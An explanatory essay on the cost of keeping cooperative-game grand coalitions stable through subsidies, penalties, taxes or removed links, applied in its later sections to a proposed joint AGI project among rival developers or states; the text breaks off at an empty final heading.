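
If the seven firms split the prize equally, each trio gets 3/7 of it, so a fine of 4/7 of the prize removes the trio's gain from leaving. With 91 players, the fine is still less than the prize, because an authority can threaten every group with the same fine.

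### Taxes that replace outside money

The three partners cannot raise a subsidy among themselves. Bejan and Gómez avoid this problem by letting a regulator tax all players, including those who leave. The regulator pays the revenue back as a subsidy only if the grand coalition stays together.

If each partner owes 1, the trio pays 3, gets 3 back as a subsidy and still has 12. A pair that leaves earns 10, pays 2 and keeps 8, the same amount it had before leaving. Since the trio's tax and subsidy cancel out, the tax could instead apply only to those who leave. *Taxation and Stability in Cooperative Games* (Zick, Polukarov and Jennings, 2013) describes the scheme this way, with no tax on the grand coalition.

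The smallest total tax equals the smallest subsidy, and *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* shows that only the total matters. The regulator could charge A the whole 3 and the others nothing. The partners would have to divide the 12 as 2, 5 and 5. If A and B left, they would keep 10 − 3 = 7, the same as they receive by staying. If B and C left, they would earn 10 untaxed, which is also what they receive by staying. Uneven taxes can be harsh, though. If one of the seven firms owed the whole 4/3, its share would be 1/3 − 4/3 = −1, a loss equal to the prize.

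The tax can also be a percentage. In *An Extension of the Core Solution Concept*, Gómez (2003) points out that raising the grand coalition's value by a factor of r has the same effect on incentives as dividing every smaller group's value by r. The partners need a factor of 1.25, so a 20% tax on the earnings of any group that leaves is enough. Gómez suggests thinking of the subsidy as a loan. The partners borrow 3, divide 15 equally and then repay 1 each. But a pair that foresees the repayment knows it will keep only 8 if it stays, and it could earn 10 alone. The loan keeps the partners together only if they owe the repayment even when they leave, which makes the repayment in effect a tax.

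### Taxing only the groups that would gain

A uniform penalty also applies to groups that have no reason to leave. Zick and colleagues instead let the authority set a different tax for each group, and look for the smallest total tax, summed over all possible groups, that keeps the grand coalition stable. This total measures how much the authority interferes with the players' alternatives. It is not revenue, since nobody pays if the taxes stop groups from leaving.

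For a given division of v(N), the best policy is to tax each group that would gain by leaving by exactly the amount of its gain, and not to tax any other group. In an anonymous game, an equal division minimizes the sum of these taxes. Under majority rule among five players, this division gives each player 1/5 of the prize, and the policies compare as follows.

| Size of the group that leaves | Member penalty of 2/15 | Group penalty of 2/5 | Tax on the gain only |
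|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/15 | 2/5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4/15 | 2/5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Sum over all 30 groups | 10 | 12 | 5 |

All three policies charge a bare majority the same amount, because it has the most to gain from leaving, but they charge other groups different amounts. A member penalty charges a group of four the most, although that group would gain only half as much by leaving as a group of three would.

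An authority can also concentrate the tax on a few groups. If A, B and C divide the 12 as 2, 8 and 2, only A and C would gain by leaving together, and a tax of 6 on that pair is enough to keep them from leaving. The total tax is the same as when the authority taxes each pair by 2 under an equal split, but B now gets two-thirds of the money.

The drawback of taxing each group separately is that it takes more information than a uniform penalty, which is a single number. Separate taxes may require a list of about 2ⁿ numbers, and the authority has to know what each group could earn and what its members currently receive.

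### Combining a penalty with a subsidy

An authority may be able to penalize players for leaving, but not heavily enough to keep the grand coalition together. *Simultaneous penalization and subsidization for stabilizing grand cooperation* (Liu, Qi and Xu, 2018) proposes charging a penalty z to those who leave while paying a subsidy ω(z) to those who stay. The penalty-subsidy function ω(z) gives the smallest subsidy that keeps the grand coalition together at each penalty z, and linear programming can calculate it.

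With a group penalty of z, each pair of partners must receive at least 10 − z, so the three need at least 1.5 × (10 − z) in total. The subsidy is therefore

ω(z) = 3 − 1.5z,

until it reaches 0 at z = 2. If the law caps the fine at 1, the sponsor has to add 1.5. For the seven firms, the function is 4/3 − 7z/3, so each unit of penalty saves 2⅓ units of subsidy.

In other games the saving per unit falls as the penalty rises. Suppose three firms could earn 10 each alone, 19 in any pair and 24 as a trio, and a sponsor wants all three in one project. Without a penalty, each firm must receive 10, so the subsidy must be 6. A penalty of 1 cuts the subsidy to 3, because each firm will then accept 9. Beyond that point, the subsidy depends on what the pairs could earn, and the penalty must rise by another 2 to eliminate the remaining 3.

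Each extra unit of penalty reduces the required subsidy by at most as much as the unit before it. Any fixed set of balanced weights gives a lower limit on the subsidy, which falls linearly as z increases, at a rate equal to the total weight on groups smaller than N. The function ω(z) is the highest of these lines, or 0 if they are all negative, so it can only get flatter as z increases. A modest penalty can therefore be worthwhile even when the authority cannot impose a full one.

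Liu's 2015 doctoral thesis, *To stabilize grand coalitions in unbalanced cooperative games*, explains why an authority might combine a subsidy with a penalty. A subsidy costs the sponsor money, while a penalty makes the players dissatisfied. By paying some subsidy, the authority can threaten a smaller penalty.

### Removing links instead of paying

If A and C can deal with each other only through B, the three partners need no subsidy. An authority that controls the connections between players could therefore cut the link between A and C and pay nothing. Cutting the link has the same effect as a tax high enough to stop A and C from leaving together.

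Könemann, Larson and Steiner (2012), in *Network Bargaining*, study which links to remove from a network where each link is a possible deal worth 1 and each player can close at most one deal. Three players who are all linked are like the majority committee of three, so they need a total of 3/2 to stay together. If one link is removed, the player still linked to both others can take the whole 1, and nobody gains by leaving.

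In larger networks, finding the smallest set of links to remove is NP-hard. Könemann and colleagues give a fast approximation for sparse networks. If no set of players has more than ω links per member, their method removes at most 8ω + 2 times as many links as necessary. If a network can be drawn without crossing links, ω is at most 3, so that factor is at most 26. They warn that the remaining links may allow fewer deals, and that the game on those links may still have an empty core.

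An authority must therefore check that the grand coalition does not need the links the authority removes. Liu's thesis includes this condition in a game where customers share the cost of opening facilities and connecting to them. The authority puts toll stations on as few connections as possible while ensuring that a stable division of the cost exists and the total cost stays the same.

### Money, or power over those who leave

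The choice between these instruments changes what the partners receive and what the authority must be able to do.

| Instrument | What the partners receive | What the authority needs |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of 3 | 5 each | 3 in cash |
| Group penalty of 2 | 4 each | Power to fine a group that has left |
| Tax of 1 per partner, returned if all stay | 4 each | Power to tax partners who have left |
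| Group penalty of 1 and subsidy of 1.5 | 4.5 each | 1.5 in cash and power to fine |
| No link between A and C | At least 8 for B, at most 4 for A and C together | Control over who can deal with whom |

A penalty costs the authority nothing, but the players bear a cost. Any two of them could have earned 10 together, and the threat of the penalty makes them accept 8. A subsidy leaves their alternatives unchanged and gives them at least as much for staying as they could earn by leaving.

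An exit fee deters only players who have already signed the agreement. Before signing, A and B can refuse an agreement with an exit fee of 2, work as a pair and keep the full 10. To bring them in, the authority must be able to charge them for staying out or offer them more for joining. A subsidy works equally well before and after they sign, since they lose it either way if they work as a pair.

Instead of a certain fine, Zick and colleagues consider an authority that puts each departing player out of business with some probability. If two departing partners earn nothing unless both survive, a risk of about 11% for each lowers their expected earnings from 10 to 8. This assumes that they care only about the average outcome, and it still requires power over players outside the coalition.

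That power is hardest to find among states, because somebody would have to impose the cost on a sovereign state that had already left. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) works through an example with four countries that can leave one at a time. Without a cost of leaving, only two of them end up in an agreement. In an agreement between countries 1, 2 and 3, a cost of 0.143 is enough to keep country 1 or country 3 from leaving. But country 4 would gain 1.424 by leaving the agreement of all four, so a uniform cost must be at least that high to make the full agreement stable.

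## What the bounds assume about a breakaway group

A country that leaves a climate agreement still benefits when the remaining members cut their emissions. The value v(S) can't reflect this, because it is a single number that doesn't depend on what anyone outside S does. The bounds also assume that everybody knows this number, that the members of S can divide their earnings freely, and that the players trust the sponsor to pay. The subsidy needed can change a lot if one of these assumptions fails.

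### When earnings depend on what the others do

In the original game, any two partners earn 10 without the third. Suppose instead that the third partner competes with them, which lowers the pair's earnings to 6. If all three split their joint earnings of 12 equally, each pair gets 8, so no pair wants to leave, and the subsidy falls from 3 to 0.

Now suppose that the pair's work also helps the partner who left. For example, if A and B limit their sales to keep prices up, C can sell as much as it likes at those prices. If a partner who leaves alone earns 5 this way, each partner must receive at least 5 to stay, so the subsidy is again 3. In the original game, the subsidy was necessary because each partner could choose between two pairs. Here, it is necessary because each partner could gain by leaving while the other two keep cooperating, although only one can do so at a time.

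In 1963 Thrall and Lucas introduced the partition function for such games, which gives a group a separate value for each way the other players might group themselves. Suppose partners A, B and C earn 12 together. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the pair earns 6 and the leaver 5. If all three separate, they earn 2 each. What A could gain by leaving therefore depends on whether B and C stay together. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, list the main conventions for predicting how the remaining players will respond.

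| Convention | What the players outside the leaving group do | A lone leaver earns | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Whatever hurts the leaving group most | 2 | 0 |
| γ | Split up into single players | 2 | 0 |
| δ | Form one group | 5 | 3 |
| Recursive | Whatever is best for themselves | 5 | 3 |

The recursive convention gives 5 because B and C earn 6 together and only 4 apart, so they stay together after A leaves. *Uncertainty and Autarky* (2026), a study of local energy markets, assumes that the other players stay in their existing groups. When players leave the grand coalition, this assumption has the same effect as δ.

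*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that the α-core is the largest possible core, so the α convention never gives a higher subsidy than the others. The α convention is also the hardest to believe. In *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, Ray gives the example of two firms that would earn 36 together if they colluded and 16 each if they competed. Either firm could flood the market and leave the other with nothing, so under α even a division that gives one firm 0 is stable. But a firm that receives less than 16 can expect to do better by competing, because its rival has no reason to ruin them both.

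Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let each group assign probabilities to what the others will do. If a partner thinks the other two will stay together with probability p, the partner expects to earn 2 + 3p by leaving. No subsidy is needed if p is at most ⅔, and above that the subsidy needed is 9p − 6. For games in which all players are alike, the paper gives conditions on these beliefs that guarantee a non-empty core. When outsiders benefit from others' cooperation, the conditions require each group to think large outside groups less likely as the number of players grows, perhaps because more players find it harder to coordinate. A sponsor who doesn't know what the players believe can make sure the subsidy is large enough by using the highest value each group could have, which gives a subsidy of 3 here.

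Once a convention gives each group a single value, the linear program works as before, but the square-root bound may fail because it requires superadditive values, and three lone leavers at 5 each add up to more than 12. The ratio can reach n. Suppose that n towns, where n is at least 3, gain 1 in total if they all help to clean a lake. If just one stays out, it gains 1 while the others only cover their costs, and if more than one stays out, nobody gains anything. Merging never lowers the combined earnings of the towns that merge, but each town must receive 1 to stay in, so the payments total n.

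The closest published work to a cost of stability with spillovers seems to be Eyckmans and Finus (2009), *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*. They assume that players leave one at a time while the rest keep cooperating, so a coalition can hold together only if it earns at least the sum of what its members would each get by leaving alone. In their four-player example, the players would get 4⅓, 7, 3 and 4⅓ by leaving, a total of 18⅔. The grand coalition earns 17⅔, which is 1 less than it needs.

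Eyckmans and Finus show how to share earnings, without an outside payment, so that the best coalition that can meet its members' claims is stable. In the example, this is a group of three, and the four players then earn 13⅓ in total. A subsidy of 1 would therefore preserve 4⅓ of earnings, whereas the original three partners needed a subsidy of 3 to prevent a loss of 2. The four players might need more than 1 if they can leave in groups. In 2018, Bachrach and colleagues named partition function games as a subject for future work, but no general bound on the subsidy seems to have followed.

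### When only the players know what they could earn

A sponsor may have to ask the players what they could earn without the others, and they have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose A and B claim they could earn 12 as a pair, when they could earn only 10. If the sponsor believes them, the smallest stable total rises from 15 to ½(12 + 10 + 10) = 16, and the only stable division is 6, 6 and 4. A and B each gain 1, C loses 1, and the subsidy rises from 3 to 4. Nobody discovers the exaggeration, because the payment keeps A and B from working as a pair.

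The bounds limit how much such claims can cost. If the sponsor knows that the partners earn 12 together and that the game is superadditive, no pair can plausibly claim more than 12. If all three pairs claim 12, the subsidy is 6, which is half of v(N). No superadditive game with three players requires a larger share. With n players, exaggerated claims cannot raise the subsidy above (√n − 1)v(N). The sponsor could refuse to pay more than 3, but would lose the coalition if the higher claims were true.

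Research on cost sharing has studied a related problem. In many of these models, everyone knows what it costs to serve each group, but only the members know how much the service is worth to them. A cost-sharing method is strategyproof if no member can gain by lying about this, and group-strategyproof if no group can gain by lying together. Bachrach and colleagues report several results:

- For set cover games, a strategyproof method by Devanur, Mihail and Vazirani recovers at least 1/(ln n + 1) of the cost. Stability alone guarantees no more than this for large groups, so truthfulness doesn't worsen the guarantee.
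- For siting facilities where costs depend on distance, the same researchers' method recovers at least 46.2%.
- For Steiner trees, a group-strategyproof method by Jain and Vazirani recovers half the cost. Skorin-Kapov's method, which did much better in tests, does not guarantee truthful reports.

Bachrach and colleagues leave open how much more the members could pay in such games if truthfulness were not required. These methods also wouldn't stop A and B from exaggerating, because the two lie about their earnings as a pair, which correspond to the costs that the models treat as public.

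Sometimes the players don't know the values either. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) describes a model by Suijs, Borm and colleagues in which each player judges a gamble by one point in its range of outcomes, lower for a cautious player and higher for an optimistic one. A group is worth whatever its most optimistic member thinks it is worth, because that member can take on the risk and pay the others fixed amounts.

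Suppose the three partners are certain to earn 12 together, while each pair is equally likely to earn 8 or 12. If all three partners are cautious and count on a pair earning only 8, they need no subsidy. If all three count on 12, they need a subsidy of 6. If only A is optimistic, A's two pairs count as 12 and the other pair as 8, so keeping all three together takes a total payment of 16, which requires a subsidy of 4.

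### When the breakaway group could itself break up

Suppose a fourth partner, D, joins the original three. A, B and C could leave D and earn 12, but they would have no stable way to divide it. A sponsor might hope to save money by ignoring groups like this.

Ray (1989), in *Credible Coalitions and the Core*, proved that the stable divisions are still exactly those in the core if only credible groups can reject a division. A single player is always credible, and a larger group is credible if it can divide its earnings so that no credible group within it would leave. Counting only credible groups would therefore not reduce the subsidy.

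To see why, suppose that a group S could give all its members more than they now receive, but S is not credible. Then however S divides its earnings, some credible group T within it can do better by leaving. This includes the division that gives everyone in S more than they receive now, so T's members would also gain by leaving the grand coalition. In the example, if A, B and C received less than 12 in total, some pair would receive less than 8 and could earn 10 by leaving. The sponsor must already pay the three at least 15 to keep the pairs from leaving, so the trio's threat doesn't raise the required payment.

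Ray's definition considers only departures from within the breakaway group. C could also tempt B away after A and B have left, and if A foresees this, A may prefer to stay. Ray explains in his lecture notes that stability is hard to define for players who look this far ahead, because a move may lead to many chains of further moves. *The Farsighted Stable Set* (2015) finds that the divisions that can be stable on their own against farsighted players are roughly those in the core. A sponsor who wants one particular division to last would therefore need about the same subsidy.

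The bargaining set is a weaker test. Under it, one player can object to another by proposing to leave with a third, but the objection fails if the player left out can match the offer. *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008) uses a game in which A and B earn 20, A and C earn 30, B and C earn 40, and all three together earn 42. Half the sum of the pairs' values is 45, so the subsidy is 45 − 42 = 3.

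Payments of 4, 14 and 24 are nevertheless in the bargaining set. Each pair receives 2 less than it could earn, so the player left out can always match an offer. If A offers B 15 and keeps 5, C can also offer B 15 and keep 25. Grabisch and Lorenzini note that the bargaining set is never empty, so under this test a sponsor would never have to pay. But C's offer only matches A's, so B might still leave with A. The test is therefore not enough for a sponsor who needs everyone to stay, because it only shows which divisions a player can defend in negotiations.

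### When players cannot divide the gains in money

Players who pool their money may want to spend it on different things. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (Martínez Mori and Toriello, 2026) gives the example of three bus riders whose fares pay for the service. A long line could serve all three, but two of them live and work downtown and could use their own fares to run a short line more often. The riders cannot compensate one another in cash, so only the right mix of services can satisfy them.

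Martínez Mori and Toriello prove that the core of such a game is never empty if no player dislikes any of the goods. If a player dislikes one, the core can be empty. In one of their examples, three players each contribute one unit of budget. Each unit spent on the first good is worth ⅔ to players 1 and 2 but makes player 3 worse off by ⅔. Each unit spent on the second good is worth ⅓ to everyone. Players 1 and 2 can get 4/3 each by spending their two units on the first good, and player 3 can get ⅓ alone. When all three cooperate, players 1 and 2 can get 4/3 each only if at least one unit goes to the first good. That leaves player 3 with at most 0, so the core is empty.

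The paper suggests modelling a subsidy as an addition to the common budget. In this example, a quarter of a unit is enough. Spending 0.75 on the first good and 2.5 on the second gives players 1 and 2 4/3 each and player 3 1/3, and no smaller budget can do this. If the players could pay one another, they wouldn't need the subsidy. Spending all three units on the second good would give each player 1, and player 3 could then pay 1/3 to each of the others.

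Limits on payments within a departing group can also remove the need for a subsidy. Ray's lecture notes discuss a solution in which every group must share its earnings as equally as it can without causing further departures. If any two of the original partners had to take 5 each when they left together, dividing the 12 as 5, 5 and 2 would be stable. C would like to leave with A or B, but could not offer either of them more than 5. The subsidy of 3 is necessary only because C can offer more when there is no such rule.

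Without free transfers, the formula based on balanced weights has no exact counterpart. Herbert Scarf proved in 1967 that a similar condition guarantees a non-empty core, but some games that fail the condition have a non-empty core too. Martínez Mori and Toriello show that checking whether a given outcome is in the core is coNP-complete, even if every player contributes the same budget and nobody dislikes any of the goods. Bachrach and colleagues left the cost of stability in games without transferable utility to future work, and there still seems to be no general bound.

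### When the players doubt the sponsor's promise

Monderer and Tennenholtz show in *K-Implementation* how an outsider can steer a game by promising payments it never has to make. In their example, two users each choose between a fast and a slow service. A user alone on the fast service gets 6, and a user alone on the slow service gets 4. If both choose the same service, each gets half as much. The outsider promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast service, and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, the first user then does better with the fast service and the second with the slow one. They choose different services, so the outsider pays nothing.

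Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the cost of securing an outcome is the sum of what each player could gain by changing only their own choice. The cost is zero exactly when the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing alone. In the original game, a partner who leaves an equal split on their own drops from 4 to 0, so keeping everyone in costs nothing by this measure. The subsidy of 3 is necessary because two partners can agree to leave together. In the game where a lone leaver earns 5, each partner gains 1 by leaving, so the cost is 3, the same as the subsidy.

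Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the outsider can see what the players do and that the players trust it to pay. A coalition's sponsor needs that trust even more, because it actually has to pay, perhaps after the players have given up their alternatives. If the three partners think there is only a 75% chance that the sponsor will pay, and they care only about the average outcome, the sponsor must promise 4 instead of 3. It could avoid promising more by depositing the 3 with a third party.

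The bounds also assume that the partners expect the sponsor to pay nothing if someone leaves. Suppose instead that every pair expects the sponsor would still give it 2 to keep part of the project going if it dropped the third partner. Leaving is then worth 12 to each pair instead of 10, and the subsidy needed to keep all three together doubles to 6.

With spillovers, a promise that the sponsor never has to keep might replace the subsidy. In the game where a lone leaver earns 5, A gains by leaving only if B and C stay together. The sponsor could promise B and C slightly more than 1 each if they split up after A leaves, and make matching promises in case B or C leaves instead. A would then expect to earn only 2 by leaving, so all three would accept 4 each and the sponsor would pay nothing. But if A left anyway, the sponsor would have to pay B and C to stop working together, which would lower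 their combined earnings from 6 to 4. A sponsor who wants cooperation would be reluctant to do that, so A has good reason to doubt the promise.

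## One AI project shared by rival developers or states

Several researchers have proposed that companies or states now competing to build the most advanced AI should build it together. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can. Such a project is a grand coalition, and some members might expect to do better by leaving and building AGI without the rest.

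### Who would hold the votes and shares

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a project that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban large training runs everywhere else, share the benefits among all signatories, and refuse to export AI chips to states that didn't sign or didn't comply. The paper does not address whether such a ban is politically feasible.

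Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on the example of Intelsat, which the US and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Votes depended on usage. The US started with 60.1% of the vote and could never fall below 50.5%, but important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members.

A draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model. The US would hold 52% of the shares, and the eight other founders (the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agree to stop training the most advanced AI models, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, but companies could not vote. The US could decide most questions alone,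 but major ones, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders would together hold 67% of the shares, just enough to meet the two-thirds vote requirement.

European proposals usually take CERN, the physics laboratory, as their model. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, would give votes only to full member states and would require a supermajority for strategic decisions. It puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies other than the US and China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led project with allies and a ban on chip exports to states without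 certified AI regulation.

Others would rather keep several projects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends a deal between the US and China under which dozens of companies make their research public and advance slowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a model in which AI companies stay private but are open to investors worldwide.

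No one appears to have published a calculation of the cost of stability for any such project. The figures below are inferences from the theorems and depend on assumptions about what a breakaway group could earn.

Those assumptions cannot come from the voting rules alone, because the rules only cover decisions inside the project and the subsidy depends on what members could do outside it. Under the draft treaty, the US could block any decision, but this veto would not reduce the subsidy a sponsor must pay if the other members could build AGI without the US.

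### A test for similar members

Similar members must each receive the highest earnings per head that any group can make. A project with n of them therefore needs no subsidy as long as no group of k members could earn more than k/n of the joint value by leaving. For five developers, the test is as follows.

| Developers who leave | Most they can earn without making a subsidy necessary | Subsidy if they could earn 70% of the joint value | Subsidy if they could earn all of it |
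|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 250% | 400% |
| 2 | 40% | 75% | 150% |
| 3 | 60% | 17% | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | 25% |

If any three of the five developers could leave and earn 70% of the joint value, they would get 23⅓% each. All five must receive that much to stay, which comes to about 117%, so the sponsor adds about 17%. This assumes that no four developers could earn more than about 93%. If any three could earn the full joint value on their own, each of the five must receive a third, and the sponsor adds about 67%.

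The large subsidies for one or two developers cannot arise in a superadditive game, because two separate pairs cannot both earn 70% of a single prize. They can arise when the developers are too optimistic. If each of the five thinks it has a 30% chance of winning the race alone, they expect 150% of the prize between them. These estimates cannot all be right, but a sponsor who wants to keep all five in the project still has to add half the prize.

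A deal between only the US and China is easier to check, because two parties cannot form overlapping groups. They need a subsidy only if the gains they each expect from going alone add up to more than the joint value. If the US expected 80% of the joint value and China 40%, the subsidy would be 20% of it.

### A leader with four followers

Developers may differ too much for this test to apply. Suppose one leader could win the whole prize with the help of any one of four followers, while the followers could win it without the leader only if all four worked together. This is the voting game [3,1,1,1,1; 4]. As in other games with one large player, the cheapest stable arrangement pays players in proportion to their votes. The leader gets ¾ of the prize and each follower gets ¼, for a total of 7/4. The sponsor must therefore add 75% of the prize, which is more than it would add for five equal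 developers and close to the maximum of 80% for any superadditive game with five players.

If the leader were slightly stronger, so that the four followers could not win even together, it would have a veto. The project would then be stable without a subsidy if the leader took the whole prize. The required subsidy therefore jumps from zero to 75% when the followers become able to match the leader, so a sponsor who helped them catch up could make the project much more expensive to hold together.

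### Parties that nobody can do without

A party that doesn't develop AI can also hold a veto. In a winner-takes-all game, if no group can win without a certain supplier's chips or a certain government's licence, the project can stay together without a subsidy. The developers may dislike the terms, because if any three of them could win with the supplier's chips, the only stable division gives the supplier everything.

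The veto may be incomplete because developers already own some chips. Suppose that any three of the five could win the whole prize with new chips, but could earn only a fraction a of it with the chips they have. Each developer must then receive a/3, and the supplier must receive 1 − a, so that three developers and the supplier together get 1. The total is

(1 − a) + 5a/3 = 1 + 2a/3,

and the sponsor adds 2a/3. If three developers could earn 30% of the prize with their old chips, the subsidy is 20%.

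A second supplier that could serve a breakaway group would remove the veto. That group would still need both a supplier and developers, so the project only has to pay whichever side requires the smaller total. Two interchangeable suppliers would require a total of 2 and the five developers require 5/3, so the subsidy returns to 67%.

The draft treaty in Forethought's 2026 note would create vetoes on purpose. It requires the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, to be encrypted so that nobody can decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. If the weights were all that a breakaway group needed, any six of the nine founders could leave with everything, and the subsidy would be 9/6 − 1 = 50%. But the treaty also gives every founder's leadership access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. If one founder's switch were enough to stop a breakaway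 group, each of the nine would have a veto, and any division of the prize among them would be stable without a subsidy. These vetoes depend on the switches still working after a government has sent soldiers or engineers into the data centres on its territory.

### Which case fits the developers of 2026

The five largest American developers are not equally strong. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that even companies close to the frontier see no business case for being second-best, and notes that Elon Musk's xAI now rents its computing capacity to Anthropic. If any two of the three leaders could win everything without the other companies, the game is the majority committee of three. The subsidy would be 50%, and the followers would receive none of the money.

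The rental deal also suggests that followers have something the leaders want. If one company pulled ahead but still needed another's chips, the industry would more closely resemble the case of one leader with four followers, and the subsidy would be closer to 75%.

The US government could have some of the power of a veto player. Suppose American developers left a project that it favoured, and it used licences or export controls to stop them selling their models. They might still gain a lot by using the models themselves, for example to speed up their own research. The formula for an incomplete veto then applies, where *a* is the part of the prize that they could earn without selling anything.

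Using this power can also weaken it abroad. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) described the US government's treatment of the company as a blow to trust in American technology when many countries were already looking for alternatives.

For now, those countries have few. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. If a project needed more than half of this capacity to win, the US would have a veto. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers cannot match the US or China in every part of AI, from chips to applications. But Forethought points out that America's partners could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, including the lithography machines that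 print the most advanced chips. If every group needed Dutch machines, the Netherlands would have a veto too. The project would still need no subsidy, but the theory would not determine how the two countries should split the gains.

Any American veto over Chinese developers is incomplete because Huawei makes AI chips in China. Chinese developers could keep working without American chips, though with much less computing capacity than their American rivals.

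Intelsat's history shows how such a position can change. In the early 1960s, European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but according to Forethought, they realised their technology wasn't good enough and negotiated the best terms they could get. By 1973, they and the other members had secured a 40% cap on the US vote and a procedure for setting up separate systems. Regional competitors followed in the 1980s. A division of shares that is stable when a project starts may need a subsidy to stay stable ten years later.

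### Antitrust law as a limit on breakaway groups

In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also working on a joint standards body, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

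A full joint project would face a further obstacle in antitrust law, which restricts agreements and mergers between competitors.

But the same law would make it harder for three developers to leave a joint project and merge. If a government exempted only the whole project from the law, any developer that left would have to work alone. In a superadditive game, the developers' separate earnings can't add up to more than the joint value, so the project would need no subsidy. The exemption would have the same effect as cutting the links between the developers so that they could deal with one another only through the project.

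The US government may be unwilling to grant such an exemption, given President Trump's opposition to a coordinated slowdown.

### Is leaving worth everything or very little?

The subsidy needed depends mainly on how much of the joint value a breakaway group could capture, and there are two very different views on this.

On the first view, the winner takes nearly everything. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a few companies will take most of the market because a frontier model costs a lot to train but little to supply to each extra user. Forethought adds that countries without AGI could lose all control over their future if another country built it first. If three of five developers could build AGI without the other two, they could leave and get almost the entire joint value, so the subsidy would be close to 67% of that value.

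On the second view, a race could ruin everyone, including the winner. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety, which could lead to catastrophic accidents, misuse or war. In the same collection, James Fearon doubts that the winner takes all for a different reason: AGI would not let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival, so even a large lead would be of limited use.

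To compare the two views, suppose that three developers who leave win the whole joint value unless the race ends in catastrophe. Let d be the probability of catastrophe, and let L be what they would lose in one, as a multiple of the joint value. If they care only about the average outcome, leaving is worth

1 − d(1 + L)

of the joint value to them. They pass the test if this is at most 60%, so the project needs no subsidy if d is at least 0.4/(1 + L).

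| Loss in a catastrophe, as a multiple of the joint value | Risk at which the project needs no subsidy |
|---|---|
| 0 (they only miss the prize) | 40% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 9 | 4% |
| 19 | 2% |

Even a lower risk reduces the subsidy. If there is a 10% risk of a loss equal to the joint value, leaving is worth 80% of that value, and the subsidy falls from 67% to 33% of it.

This calculation assumes that the shared project removes the danger. If an outside rival keeps racing, the members face much of the same risk whether they stay or leave. Suppose the risk is 10% after a breakup and 8% with the project intact, and the loss is again equal to the joint value. The project is then worth 0.84 and leaving is worth 0.80, so the subsidy is 59% of the project's value. Fear of catastrophe might therefore give members little reason to stay in an American project that left China racing.

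L also counts only what the leavers would lose. A catastrophe would hurt billions of other people, but a company that ignores them would not find leaving any less attractive. Members may also disagree about the danger, and those who worry least have the most to gain by leaving. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that in September 2026 OpenAI was asking for someone to slow the race, but a subsidy based on one developer's fears could be too small for another that worries less.

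Enforcement can lower the value of leaving even for members who aren't worried at all. In their summary of *AI 2040*, Luisa Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99% of the computing capacity that matters for AI is in large data centres, and that governments could require the owners to declare them. A secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. In the scenario, the US and China can also destroy each other's AI hardware, so a country that openly broke the deal could lose the hardware it needs to profit from doing so.

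### When the members share a cost instead of a race

Bridge powers that want their own frontier model are in a different position from companies racing for a prize. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people will use it, so each new member of a joint project lowers the cost for the rest.

Suppose a project costs $20 billion, close to their projection for the leading computing cluster in 2028, and each of eight countries would gain $3 billion from it. Together they would gain $24 billion, or $4 billion after paying for the project. Seven countries would be only $1 billion better off, and six could not cover the cost. The game is therefore convex and needs no subsidy. If the eight countries split the cost equally, each comes out $0.5 billion ahead, and no group could do better by leaving.

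That changes if the partners let everyone use the model. A country that stays out then gains $3 billion without paying, and the other seven still have a reason to build the model. Each of the eight must receive $3 billion to stay in, or $24 billion in total, but they have only $4 billion to divide. The sponsor must add $20 billion, the entire cost of the project.

This matters for a CERN for AI because CFG suggests that the institution could begin by publishing its models openly, so that small companies can build on them. For models too dangerous to publish, the blueprint proposes licences or paid access. Charging outsiders enough would also give members less reason to leave and use the models without contributing.

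### The percentages in money

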